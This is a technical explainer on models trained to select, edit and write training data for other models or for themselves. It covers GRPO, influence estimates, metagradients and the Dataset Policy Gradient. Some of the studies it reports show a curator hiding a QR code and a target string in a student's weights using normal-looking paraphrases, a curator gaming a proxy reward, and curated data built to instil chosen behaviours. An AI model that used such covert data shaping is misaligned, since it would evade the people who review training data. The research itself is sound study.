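# Models that learn to select, edit and write training data for other models and for themselves

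## What does it mean for one model to curate another's training data?

Data curation is the work of preparing the text a language model learns from, which includes choosing documents, throwing others out, cleaning them up, and sometimes writing new ones. Developers have mostly done this with hand-written rules and, more recently, by giving instructions to an existing model. A newer approach trains a model to curate data and rewards it according to how well a second model performs after training on that data. The model that selects, edits or writes the data is the *curator*, and the model that trains on the result is the *student*. Many researchers call the curator the teacher or the generator, and the student the target model.

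### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

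Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then kept going, with text about other politicians, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training such a base model further, answered in two sentences.

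That further training is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For a question $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{d} \log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x, y_{<d}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model finds the example response likely. Later stages use human preferences between responses, or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. The amounts of data differ a lot: Lambert puts Tülu 3's recipe at about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only some 10,000 prompts for the final stage of reinforcement learning.

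Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces this by leaving each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and training a small add-on, so that the model computes with $W' = W + \gamma BA$. Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 add-on has 65,536. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the add-on could store. LoRA is useful for curation because a developer may have to train many students to find out whether a dataset is good, and each one takes less memory to train.

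Much post-training data is now synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. According to Lambert, models produce new prompts from a few seed examples, modify existing prompts, write the responses, and filter out the bad ones. The datasets have grown from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca (2023) to roughly 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

### Selecting, editing and writing

Suppose that a pool of web pages contains this short encyclopedia entry:

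> Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world. Home | Photos | Book a tour. It reaches a depth of 1,642 metres and holds about a fifth of the world's unfrozen fresh surface water. Ice covers it from about January to May.

A curator that *selects* decides whether the student trains on a page, or how much weight the page gets, without changing its text. The right decision depends on the student and the test. A page of geography facts is more useful to a model that will face geography questions than to one that will write Python, and it is of little use to either if the pool already has forty pages with the same facts.

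A curator that *edits* makes small changes to the page. It might delete the stray menu and replace "It" with "Lake Baikal" in the sentence about depth so that the sentence makes sense on its own.

A curator that *writes* produces text that was not in the pool. From the same entry, it could write a question about the depth of the world's deepest lake (1,642 metres), or a practice problem about how long a probe sinking at two metres a second takes to reach the bottom (821 seconds). Writing gives the curator the most freedom and the most room for error. If it changes "deepest" to "largest", the student trains on a mistake, because Baikal is the largest freshwater lake by volume but not by area.

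None of these operations requires a trained curator. A fixed filter can select by dropping every page under fifty words, and edit by stripping out anything that looks like a menu. An ordinary chat model can do all three when prompted, for example to rate pages for educational value or turn them into questions and answers. It may do this well, but its criteria for a good training example come from its general training and don't change with the student's performance. *Learned curation* means curation by a model trained for the task, so that its choices shift towards whatever earned a high reward. When a trained curator beats a crude filter, most of its lead may come from being a capable language model. Comparing it with the same model, prompted but not trained to curate, isolates the effect of the training.

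### Learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning is of limited use for training a curator, because nobody has a collection of ideal training sets for the curator to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt.

Lambert explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the room's temperature, and the *action* is turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is a prompt, and the action is usually the whole response, which gets a single reward. For a curator, the prompt might contain the Baikal entry, and the action might be a keep-or-drop decision, a cleaned-up page or a set of new questions.

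The most widely known demonstration on language models is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had a base model attempt problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, it had seen the models being trained exploit them to collect reward without doing the task better. Training data is harder to judge than the answer to a sum, because no simple rule can check whether a page will teach a model well.

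DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and so do many of those who train curators. The older standard method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output receives a reward $r_i$. If $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, the output's advantage is

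$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on such algorithms, explains that an output has a positive advantage if it scored above the group's mean and a negative advantage if it scored below. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

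If a curator writes four training sets from one prompt, and the students trained on them score 50, 54, 58 and 62 on a test, the mean is 56 and the standard deviation is about 4.5. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the curator becomes more likely to write sets like the last two. If all four students had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the curator would learn nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this effect for problems that a model always or never solves. It also describes a workaround, which is to collect outputs with non-zero advantages and update the model only when there are enough of them.

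A less obvious problem is that dividing by the standard deviation can turn noise into a strong training signal for the curator. Students that score 50.0, 50.4, 50.8 and 51.2 produce exactly the same advantages as the four above, even if the differences are pure luck. Student scores do vary by luck, for instance with the order of the training examples.

### The two-level objective

The whole arrangement fits in one line. Let $\phi$ be the curator's parameters, $D$ a training set that the curator $C_\phi$ produces, $L$ the student's training loss and $S$ the student's score on a chosen test:

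$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim C_\phi}\big[\, S(\theta_D) \,\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_D = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; D).$$

The goal is to choose the curator's parameters so that a student trained on the curator's data scores as high as possible on average. The right-hand part of the formula is the *inner loop*, which trains the student, and the left-hand part is the *outer loop*, which trains the curator. The student has no access to the test, and the curator never trains directly on the student's loss, so the data is the only link between them. In practice, the student trains for a fixed number of steps from some starting point and doesn't reach the exact minimum. The best data for a student that takes ten steps may be poor data for one that takes ten thousand. Because the curator is fitted to the test in the outer loop, a fair final evaluation needs different questions.

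Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, studied a version with a very simple curator. They start from a large, low-quality set of $N$ question-response pairs and a small trusted set, and solve

$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\; L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega)\, L(\theta'; x^i, y^i).$$

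The curator here is a list of $N$ numbers, $\omega$, one for each pair. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns them into positive weights that add up to one, which rules out the useless solution of ignoring all the data. Xiao and colleagues prove that the best weights fall entirely on pairs that are compatible with doing well on the trusted set, whereas mixing the two datasets leaves every bad pair at full weight. The proof assumes that a single setting of the model's parameters could fit every pair in the noisy set perfectly. That is plausible for a large model and a small fine-tuning set, but much less so for pretraining, where no model predicts every next token. A list of weights also cannot score pairs outside the list, while a curator that reads the text can judge new pages.

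The direct way to reward a curator is to train a student on the curator's data and measure the student's performance, which gives a *grounded reward*. Training a student for every reward takes a lot of compute. For comparison, DeepSeek's first reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million outputs in all. Checking an answer takes almost no compute, but a curator on that schedule would need a newly trained student for each output. Researchers therefore shrink the student, shorten its training, or use a *proxy reward*, a substitute that takes less compute, such as a quality score or an estimate of difficulty. Two other quantities help connect data with results. *Influence* is an estimate of how much training on one example changes the student's score on a chosen test. A *metagradient* is the derivative of the student's final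 score with respect to a training choice, such as the weight of one example, computed back through the training steps.

### Training another model, or training itself

So far the curator and the student have been separate models. A separate curator can be larger or smaller than the student, and once trained it can prepare data for students created later. A model can also be its own curator, writing data and then training on it. This data, sometimes together with training settings such as the learning rate, is called a *self-edit*, as in the 2025 method SEAL. The objective keeps its form, but $\phi$ and $\theta$ are now the same weights, so every update to the student also changes the curator that writes the next batch.

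Xiao and colleagues moved part of the way towards this. Selection had a drawback for them, because dropping a pair with a bad response also discards a good question. Their second method keeps the question, has the current model write several new responses to it, and uses the trusted set, which comes from outside the model, to decide how much each response should count.

### Learning to Teach and Reinforcement Teaching

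Training a policy to choose a student model's data is an older idea than current language models. In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018) objected that earlier teaching schemes relied on fixed rules, typically "easy examples first", or assumed that the ideal student was already known. Their curator was a small neural network that kept or dropped each example in a random training batch. Its inputs described the example (such as its label), the student (how long it had trained and how accurate it was), and the two together (such as the student's current loss on that example).

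The curator's reward depended on how quickly the student learned. If the student first passed a set accuracy on held-out data at batch $t$, out of a maximum of $T'$, the curator received $-\log(t/T')$. This reward was zero if the student needed all $T'$ batches and about 2.3 if it needed a tenth of them. Fan and colleagues trained the curator on one half of each dataset and then had it teach a new student on the other half. On handwritten digits, the new student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the examples needed by a student trained without the curator. The share of examples needed was about 50% for small photographs and 75% for film reviews. They also compared the curator with a control that dropped the same proportion of examples at random, so the gain did not come merely from training on fewer examples.

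The curator learned different strategies for different tasks. On both image tasks, it dropped more and more of the easy examples as training went on. On the film reviews, it started with easy examples, much like the traditional easy-first rule. A single hand-written rule would not have suited both. The curator also worked with new students. One trained with a simple network on digits sped up the training of a much deeper network on photographs. Gains in final accuracy were smaller than gains in speed. With a curator rewarded for accuracy instead of speed, the student reached 89.46% on film reviews, compared with 88.54% without a curator and 88.80% with the easy-first rule.

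Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, thought this design too closely tied to one task. They wanted a teacher that could adjust any part of a student's training, and one that read the student's behaviour, in the form of sampled inputs and outputs, in place of hand-picked features. They also changed the reward. Their teacher lost a point for every step the student spent below a target performance, and gained or lost by however much the student had just improved or got worse:

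$$r = -\mathbb{1}[\,m(\theta) < m^*\,] + m(\theta') - m(\theta),$$

where $m$ is the student's performance, $m^*$ the target, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ the student before and after the teacher's action. The improvement term leaves the best possible policy unchanged and tells the teacher sooner which actions helped.

Their students were image classifiers and small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. The teacher chose starting positions or goals for the agents and set the step size for the classifiers. On a simulated robot arm, students whose teacher used the new reward scored 34.55, against 14.18 with the 2018 reward, on a measure that combines speed and final skill. In a small grid world the scores were 26.54 and 23.6, too close to establish a difference over ten runs. The step-size teacher did better than the best constant step size on two simple image datasets and worse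 on a harder one.

Lewandowski and colleagues noted that the teacher in their approach could not have too many actions to choose from. This limit matters for curators that write, because a paragraph has more possible wordings than anyone could list, while a keep-or-drop decision has only two options. Pretrained language models made the larger space workable because they already assign most of their probability to sensible text before any training on rewards.

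## How is the curator rewarded for what the student learns?

A training set may contain thousands of examples, but the student trained on it gets only one test score. In the largest experiment in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), each student trained on 98,304 short texts. A good score shows that the set worked as a whole, but not which texts helped, made no difference or did harm. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

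A curator that has only the overall score can't easily tell which examples helped. Suppose that each of 1,000 examples raises or lowers the score by 0.01 points. One helpful example adds 0.01, while the other 999 together shift the score by roughly 0.3 points at random. The curator would need to average over about a thousand trained students to reduce that noise to the size of the example's own effect.

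To set the curator's reward, researchers can retrain students on different subsets of the data, estimate each example's effect from gradients at one point in training, differentiate through the whole training run, or use a substitute measure that takes less compute than training a student.

### A student with one parameter

The differences show up in a student small enough to work out by hand. Its only parameter, $\theta$, starts at 0. Its test loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, so the ideal value is 1, and its score is the negative of that loss, which starts at −0.5. Example A has the training loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2$ and pulls the parameter towards 2. Example B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta+1)^2$ and pulls it towards −1. The student trains by plain gradient descent, which moves the parameter against the slope of the loss, and the learning rate, which multiplies each step, is 0.1.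 At $\theta = 0$ the slopes are −2 for A and +1 for B, so one step on both gives

$$\theta' = 0 - 0.1 \times (-2 + 1) = 0.1.$$

The score rises to −0.405, a gain of 0.095. If the curator simply receives this gain as its reward for the set, B earns as much as A, although B pulled the student the wrong way. The other methods separate them:

| Reward | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the whole set | +0.095 | +0.095 |
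| Retraining on the example alone | +0.18 | −0.105 |
| First-order influence | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Metagradient | +0.18 | −0.09 |

With only two examples, GRPO would erase the differences between the last three rows, because it converts any two unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. In larger groups, the advantages depend on the order of the rewards and their relative spacing. A useful measure of an estimate is therefore its rank correlation with the results of real retraining, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

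### Retraining and measuring

Training on A alone moves the parameter to 0.2 and raises the score by 0.18. Training on B alone moves it to −0.1 and lowers the score by 0.105. These effects add up to 0.075, but training on both raises the score by 0.095, because the value of an example depends on what else the student trains on. Removing A from the pair lowers the score by 0.2, which is more than the 0.18 that A adds alone.

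The Shapley value, from game theory, settles this fairly by averaging an example's contribution over all the subsets it could join. In the toy case it gives 0.19 to A and −0.095 to B, which add up to exactly 0.095. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the theoretical gold standard in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, but it requires training a student on every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added example. Twenty examples already have more than a million subsets.

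Curators that learn by training students and measuring them usually get one reward for a whole batch of data. SEAL gives one reward per self-edit, and SOAR, a method for writing practice problems, gives one per set of problems. The measurement involves no approximation, but the result depends partly on chance. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates the error of any prediction about a student into a part that a better method could remove and a part that no method can trace to an example, because it comes from the random starting weights and the order of the data.

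### First-order influence

An influence estimate avoids retraining. For one step of plain gradient descent, training on an example $z$ changes the score by approximately

$$\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(\theta; z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. The estimate is positive if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the test loss. For A it is $0.1 \times (-1) \times (-2) = 0.2$, and for B it is $0.1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -0.1$. The estimate for A is a little too high because the test loss flattens as the parameter approaches 1, and the formula uses the slope from before the step.

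The computation takes one gradient for the test and one for each example. *OptiSelect* (2026) gives a short history of such estimates. Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Their formula places the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, between the two gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries. TracIn (2020) left out the inverse Hessian and summed the gradient products over several training checkpoints. LESS (2024) adapted this method to the optimizer that language-model developers use and applied it to selecting fine-tuning data. Optimsyn uses influence estimates to reward a model that writes examples.

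Ilyas and Engstrom tested two of the strongest earlier estimators by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing its actual test loss with the predicted loss. The rank correlation was 0.25 for a small image classifier. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the estimators did no better than guessing. The test is demanding because removing a random 1% of the data barely changes the loss, and an estimator that fails it may still identify the very best and worst examples. But GRPO often compares very similar texts, such as several paraphrases of one article, where small differences matter.

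### Metagradients

The third method attaches a weight $w_i$ to each example, which multiplies that example's loss during training, and asks how the final score would respond to a tiny change in the weight:

$$\tau_i = \left.\frac{\partial S(\theta_T(w))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1},$$

where $\theta_T(w)$ are the student's parameters after $T$ steps with weights $w$. In the toy case, $\theta' = 0.2\,w_A - 0.1\,w_B$. The slope of the score at $\theta' = 0.1$ is 0.9, and multiplying gives 0.18 for A and −0.09 for B. (That A gets the same value as in retraining alone is a coincidence of these numbers.) After a single step the result is close to the influence estimate. Over hundreds of steps the two can diverge widely, because an early example changes the parameters at which the student meets every later example, and the metagradient follows that effect to the end.

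Computing this gradient means applying the chain rule backwards from the final score through every step of training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that doing this naively would take terabytes of storage even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the student's state at a few points and recreates the states in between by rerunning parts of the training. For 1,024 steps divided into 32 segments at each level, it keeps on the order of 64 states and does the equivalent of two extra training runs. Differentiating through a backward pass adds more work, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that in practice the whole process takes three to five times as much computation as training the student once.

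This is efficient for a curator because one such computation gives a reward for every example in the set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the same numbers also predict the effect of removing any subset. Explaining each test question separately multiplies the computation, but a curator needs only the derivative of one overall score.

In the 1% removal test, the metagradient predictions had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because a metagradient is a linear approximation and the true response is curved. They also kept the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the figures measure how well the method predicts changes to one run. A curator has to predict what will help the next student, which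 will be trained on different texts in a different order.

Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training routines are often infinite or otherwise useless, because a tiny change to the data can send training down a different path. They had to choose settings that made training respond smoothly to such changes, for instance by scaling down the network's final output, and this slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the rest. Students that start from a pretrained language model are in a similar position, because their early training is already done.

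Engstrom and colleagues used these tools to select data. Their curator, much like Xiao and colleagues', was a list of numbers. Starting with 270,679 fine-tuning examples, they repeatedly raised or lowered the number of copies of each according to its metagradient. Gemma-2B trained on the result scored 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 41.2% with all the data and 41.8% with data chosen by LESS. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 36.7%, against 35.2% for both alternatives. These gains are modest, and Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising when a handful of test samples determines 270,679 numbers. DataRater applies metagradients to a curator that reads the text.

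### Proxy rewards

A proxy reward is computed without training the student. If the proxy is difficulty, the reward might be the student's current loss on each example, which in the toy case is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The curator would then prefer A, which happens to be the right choice. But if the ideal value were −1 instead of 1, A would be the harmful example and would still earn 2.

Thrush and colleagues show how a plausible proxy can fail. They wanted a curator to write text that would improve a student's Spanish. In one comparison, they rewarded the curator according to the probability that its text was in Spanish, as estimated by fastText, a standard language classifier. By step 59 of 120, a sample from this curator had degenerated into "en el año" repeated over and over. Repeating a few Spanish words is an easy way to get a high score from a classifier, and students trained on this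 curator's output became worse at predicting Spanish text. The curator did no better when the reward was similarity to Spanish stories, whether measured by meaning or by the number of letters that would have to change to turn one text into the other.

### The Dataset Policy Gradient

To reward a writing curator for the student's actual learning, Thrush and colleagues combined metagradients with reinforcement learning. They call the method the Dataset Policy Gradient, and one round of it works as follows:

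1. The curator receives a batch of prompts and writes several texts for each, four in these experiments.
2. All the texts go into one training set, and a fresh copy of the student trains on it. Every example's weight stays at 1, so the weights have no effect on training. They are there only so that the algorithm can differentiate with respect to them.
3. The algorithm measures the student's score and computes the metagradient, which contains one number per text.
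4. GRPO takes those numbers as rewards and compares each text with the others written from the same prompt.
5. The curator's parameters change accordingly, and the next round starts again from the original student.

A text can therefore get a high reward only by moving the student towards the goal, however it reads to a person. The curator's prompt doesn't have to mention the goal, and it never did in these experiments. Thrush and colleagues mostly trained one student on all the texts instead of a separate student on each quarter of them, which was faster and made a negligible difference.

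It isn't obvious that this is legitimate. When the curator's parameters change, the *probability* of each text changes, while a metagradient describes a change in *weight*. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average score of students trained on data from a curator with parameters $\phi$, which is the quantity to maximize. Now define a substitute, $J'(\phi)$, in which the texts still come from the current curator $\phi_0$ and each gets the weight $C_\phi(x)/C_{\phi_0}(x)$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The chain rule gives

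$$\nabla_\phi J'(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim C_{\phi_0}}\left[\sum_{i} \tau_i\, \nabla_\phi \log C_\phi(x_i)\Big|_{\phi=\phi_0}\right],$$

which is an ordinary policy gradient with the metagradients $\tau_i$ as rewards. Making a text 10% more probable and making it count 10% more have the same effect on the student's average training step. They differ in how much the steps vary, since in one case the text turns up more often and in the other it pulls harder each time. The theorem bounds the damage from that difference:

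$$\|\nabla J(\phi_0) - \nabla J'(\phi_0)\| = O\!\left(\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per training step. The approximation is good if batches are large and the learning rate is small compared with the length of the run. At a fixed learning rate, a run a hundred times longer makes the second term ten times larger.

The proof assumes that the training loss is convex (has a single valley), that the curator and the score are smooth, and that the student is trained by plain gradient descent on random batches. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the successful experiments used Adam instead of plain gradient descent and GRPO instead of the simple policy gradient in the proof. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam. For now, the theorem explains why the method is reasonable, but the evidence that it works comes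 from the experiments.

### A QR code in the weights

Thrush and colleagues chose strange goals because a model would be very unlikely to achieve them by accident. In every experiment, the curator was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, prompted to paraphrase a Wikipedia article.

The first goal was to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 125 million parameters. The code was meant to appear in the upper left corner of the output matrix, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. Each of the 441 numbers in this 21-by-21 corner was supposed to rise or fall during training according to the pattern. In each of 200 outer steps, the curator wrote four paraphrases of each of 24,576 articles, or 98,304 in all, and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. A whole-set reward would have given the curator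 one score per outer step, or 200 in total, while metagradients gave it one per paraphrase, or almost 20 million. When GPT-2 trained on paraphrases from the finished curator, the rises and falls formed a QR code that scans. Thrush and colleagues had the resources to run this only once, and they did not check it separately on unseen articles during training.

They studied a smaller picture more carefully, the number 67 drawn in six rows of seven pixels, and tested the curator on articles it had not seen in training. They compared inner loops of 1, 8 and 96 steps, kept the total number of paraphrases equal, and always judged the result on a student that trained for 96 steps. Longer inner loops tended to do better and progress more steadily. Only the 96-step version with Adam produced a perfect picture. Its first attempt narrowly failed, and the second, with a different sample of articles, succeeded.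 At the end, the curator's texts still read like ordinary paraphrases, so a person checking the data would have had little reason for suspicion.

When the goal was to shrink the output matrix as a whole, however, the texts became strings of unrelated words. The reward didn't depend on whether the text made sense, and the settings included no penalty for drifting away from the original chat model. The matrix shrank only slightly, partly because 96 steps of training can't change it much.

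### An unprompted switch of language

The next goal was closer to ordinary curation. The student, now also Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, had to get better at predicting passages from LAMBADA, a collection of stories, in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English, and the prompt did not mention translation. Each reward came from training the student for a single step on 1,024 texts, and the curator trained for 120 outer steps.

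With metagradients through Adam, the curator switched to the right language in all four cases. In the Spanish run, the samples first took on the style of the stories, with characters and dialogue in English, and later turned into Spanish. The texts also remained varied. Thrush and colleagues then trained students on 10 million tokens from each curator, far more training than the single step used to compute each reward. They measured the students' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on stories not used in the rewards.

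| Student's additional training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Paraphrases from the untrained curator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Curator rewarded with metagradients, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Curator rewarded with metagradients, plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Curator rewarded with the whole set's score | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
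| Curator rewarded by the language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| LAMBADA training stories themselves | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

Paraphrases from the untrained curator made the student slightly worse, so the whole improvement came from the curator's training. The trained curator's data also helped a student it had never trained for, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose perplexity on the Spanish stories fell from 163.0 to 20.2. But that model is very closely related to the student the curator was trained for. Training directly on the target stories works better when they are available, as the last row shows.

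The last goal was to make the student predict a particular 32-character identifier, a random-looking string of digits and letters. No paraphrase contained it at the start, but the curator found it over 360 outer steps, presumably because a text that shares a fragment with the identifier gets a slightly higher reward than one that doesn't. At step 109 the curator wrote a row of zeros in the format of an identifier, at step 159 it wrote garbled repetitions of a few fragments, and by step 209 it wrote a complete identifier followed by an unrelated mathematics problem. With plain gradient descent or a whole-set reward, the curator never produced any part of the string more often than before.

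### Why the optimizer made a difference

Plain gradient descent failed at the picture and the identifier even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates. The explanation probably starts with how Adam scales its updates, dividing each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. On the first step, this estimate equals the size of the current gradient, so each parameter moves by about the learning rate, in a direction set by the sign of the combined gradient.

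In the toy case the combined slope is −1, and Adam moves the parameter to 0.1, as before. If A's weight rises by 1%, the slope becomes −1.02, but the parameter still moves to 0.1. The metagradients of both examples are now practically zero, while the influence formula still gives +0.2 and −0.1. A small change in weight matters only where the examples' gradients almost cancel, because there it can change the direction of the step. In a student with millions of parameters, a text therefore earns its reward mainly through parameters where the batch's gradients nearly cancel. The influence formula treats all parameters alike, and a few with large gradients can dominate it. This follows from Adam's update rule, but Thrush and colleagues did not test whether it explains their results.

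Two other groups have measured the mismatch directly. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. An example's value therefore depends on the optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left single examples out of single training steps and retrained to measure the effect. Their students used AdamW, a common variant of Adam. With GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the measured effects, while estimates that followed AdamW's actual updates reached 0.84. With Llama 3.2 1B at its lowest learning rate, the figures were 0.33 and 0.67.

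The experiments with pictures do not isolate this error, because when Thrush and colleagues computed rewards through plain gradient descent, they also trained the test student with it. The rewards were therefore correct for that student, which may simply have been harder to steer. The table above gives a cleaner comparison, since every student in it trained with Adam. Rewards computed through plain gradient descent cut the Spanish perplexity from 204 to 54, and rewards computed through Adam cut it to 31, although the texts were not in Spanish. The simpler estimate captured much of the benefit for this ordinary goal, but the details of the optimizer seem to matter more as the goal becomes more exact. Disappointing results with influence functions may also be due less to the idea than to formulas written for an optimizer that hardly anyone uses to train language models.

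### Larger students, longer runs and other goals

The students in these experiments were very small by current standards. Thrush and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters, and Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models of up to 2 billion. The inner loop of the Dataset Policy Gradient ran for at most 96 steps, and for only one step with the 1-billion-parameter student, because longer loops took too much compute. The test with 10 million tokens shows that data optimized for one step can remain useful for roughly 150 steps, but a pretraining run has many thousands.

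Longer runs may cause problems because the theorem's error term grows with their length. Deng and colleagues also found that even estimates matched to AdamW get worse with longer runs and higher learning rates. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation fell from 0.67 at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28 at $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Their estimates involve approximations that exact metagradients avoid, but both use a linear approximation of a nonlinear response. When choosing data during training, Deng and colleagues found that estimating effects only a few steps ahead often worked as well as estimating them to the end of the run, or better. Short inner loops may therefore limit everyday goals less than they limited drawing pictures.

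The score must also be differentiable, meaning that it has to change smoothly with the student's parameters. The probability of a given sentence does, but whether a program passes its tests or a judge approves of an answer does not. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found a way to use the Dataset Policy Gradient for goals of this kind. They wanted fine-tuning data that would make Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, show a chosen behaviour, such as answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century, with another language model as the judge. For each test question $x$ they prepared answers $y^+$ that show the behaviour and neutral answers $y^-$, and rewarded the curator through

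$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right].$$

This score rises as the student becomes more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second. The curator rewrote the responses in real fine-tuning examples, and each reward came from one step of student training. Ye and colleagues used the judge only afterwards, to read the answers of students fine-tuned on sets of about 150 examples. A second, stronger judge, not used in the search, then checked the results in case the first was easy to fool. Of 9,119 datasets, 6,575 passed, but the total includes datasets from three other search methods. Even when a dataset passed, the behaviour was often infrequent, and some behaviours did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

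Such a substitute works only if someone can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. That is feasible for a style or an opinion but much harder for a long proof or a working program, where many different answers are right. For goals like these, a curator still depends on proxies or on training students and measuring them, which is slow but works with any score.

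## How does a model learn to select training data?

A curator can select training data at different levels. For pretraining, the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) separates choosing which documents to keep from choosing how much text to draw from each domain, such as science or sport. In reinforcement learning, the curator chooses which problems the student should practise on.

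How a selector can learn depends largely on what it chooses. Metagradients can train a selector of documents because the student's score changes smoothly with a document's weight. Choosing a mixture of domains involves a series of decisions spread over a long training run, and differentiating through that run would take a great deal of compute. Reinforcement learning can instead use records of earlier runs. It also suits choosing practice problems, where the student samples its answers and a checker marks them right or wrong.

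### Rating documents with metagradients

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used a network that reads the text in place of Engstrom and colleagues' list of numbers. Their rater has 50 million parameters and gives each text $x$ a rating $\phi(x)$. It learns in a loop:

1. A student draws a batch of texts, and the rater rates them. A softmax turns the ratings into weights:

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x' \in \text{batch}} e^{\phi(x')}}.$$

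2. The student takes a training step in which each text's gradient counts in proportion to its weight. It then does the same with a second batch.
3. The algorithm measures the student's loss on held-out text and computes, back through both steps, how that loss depends on the rater's parameters.
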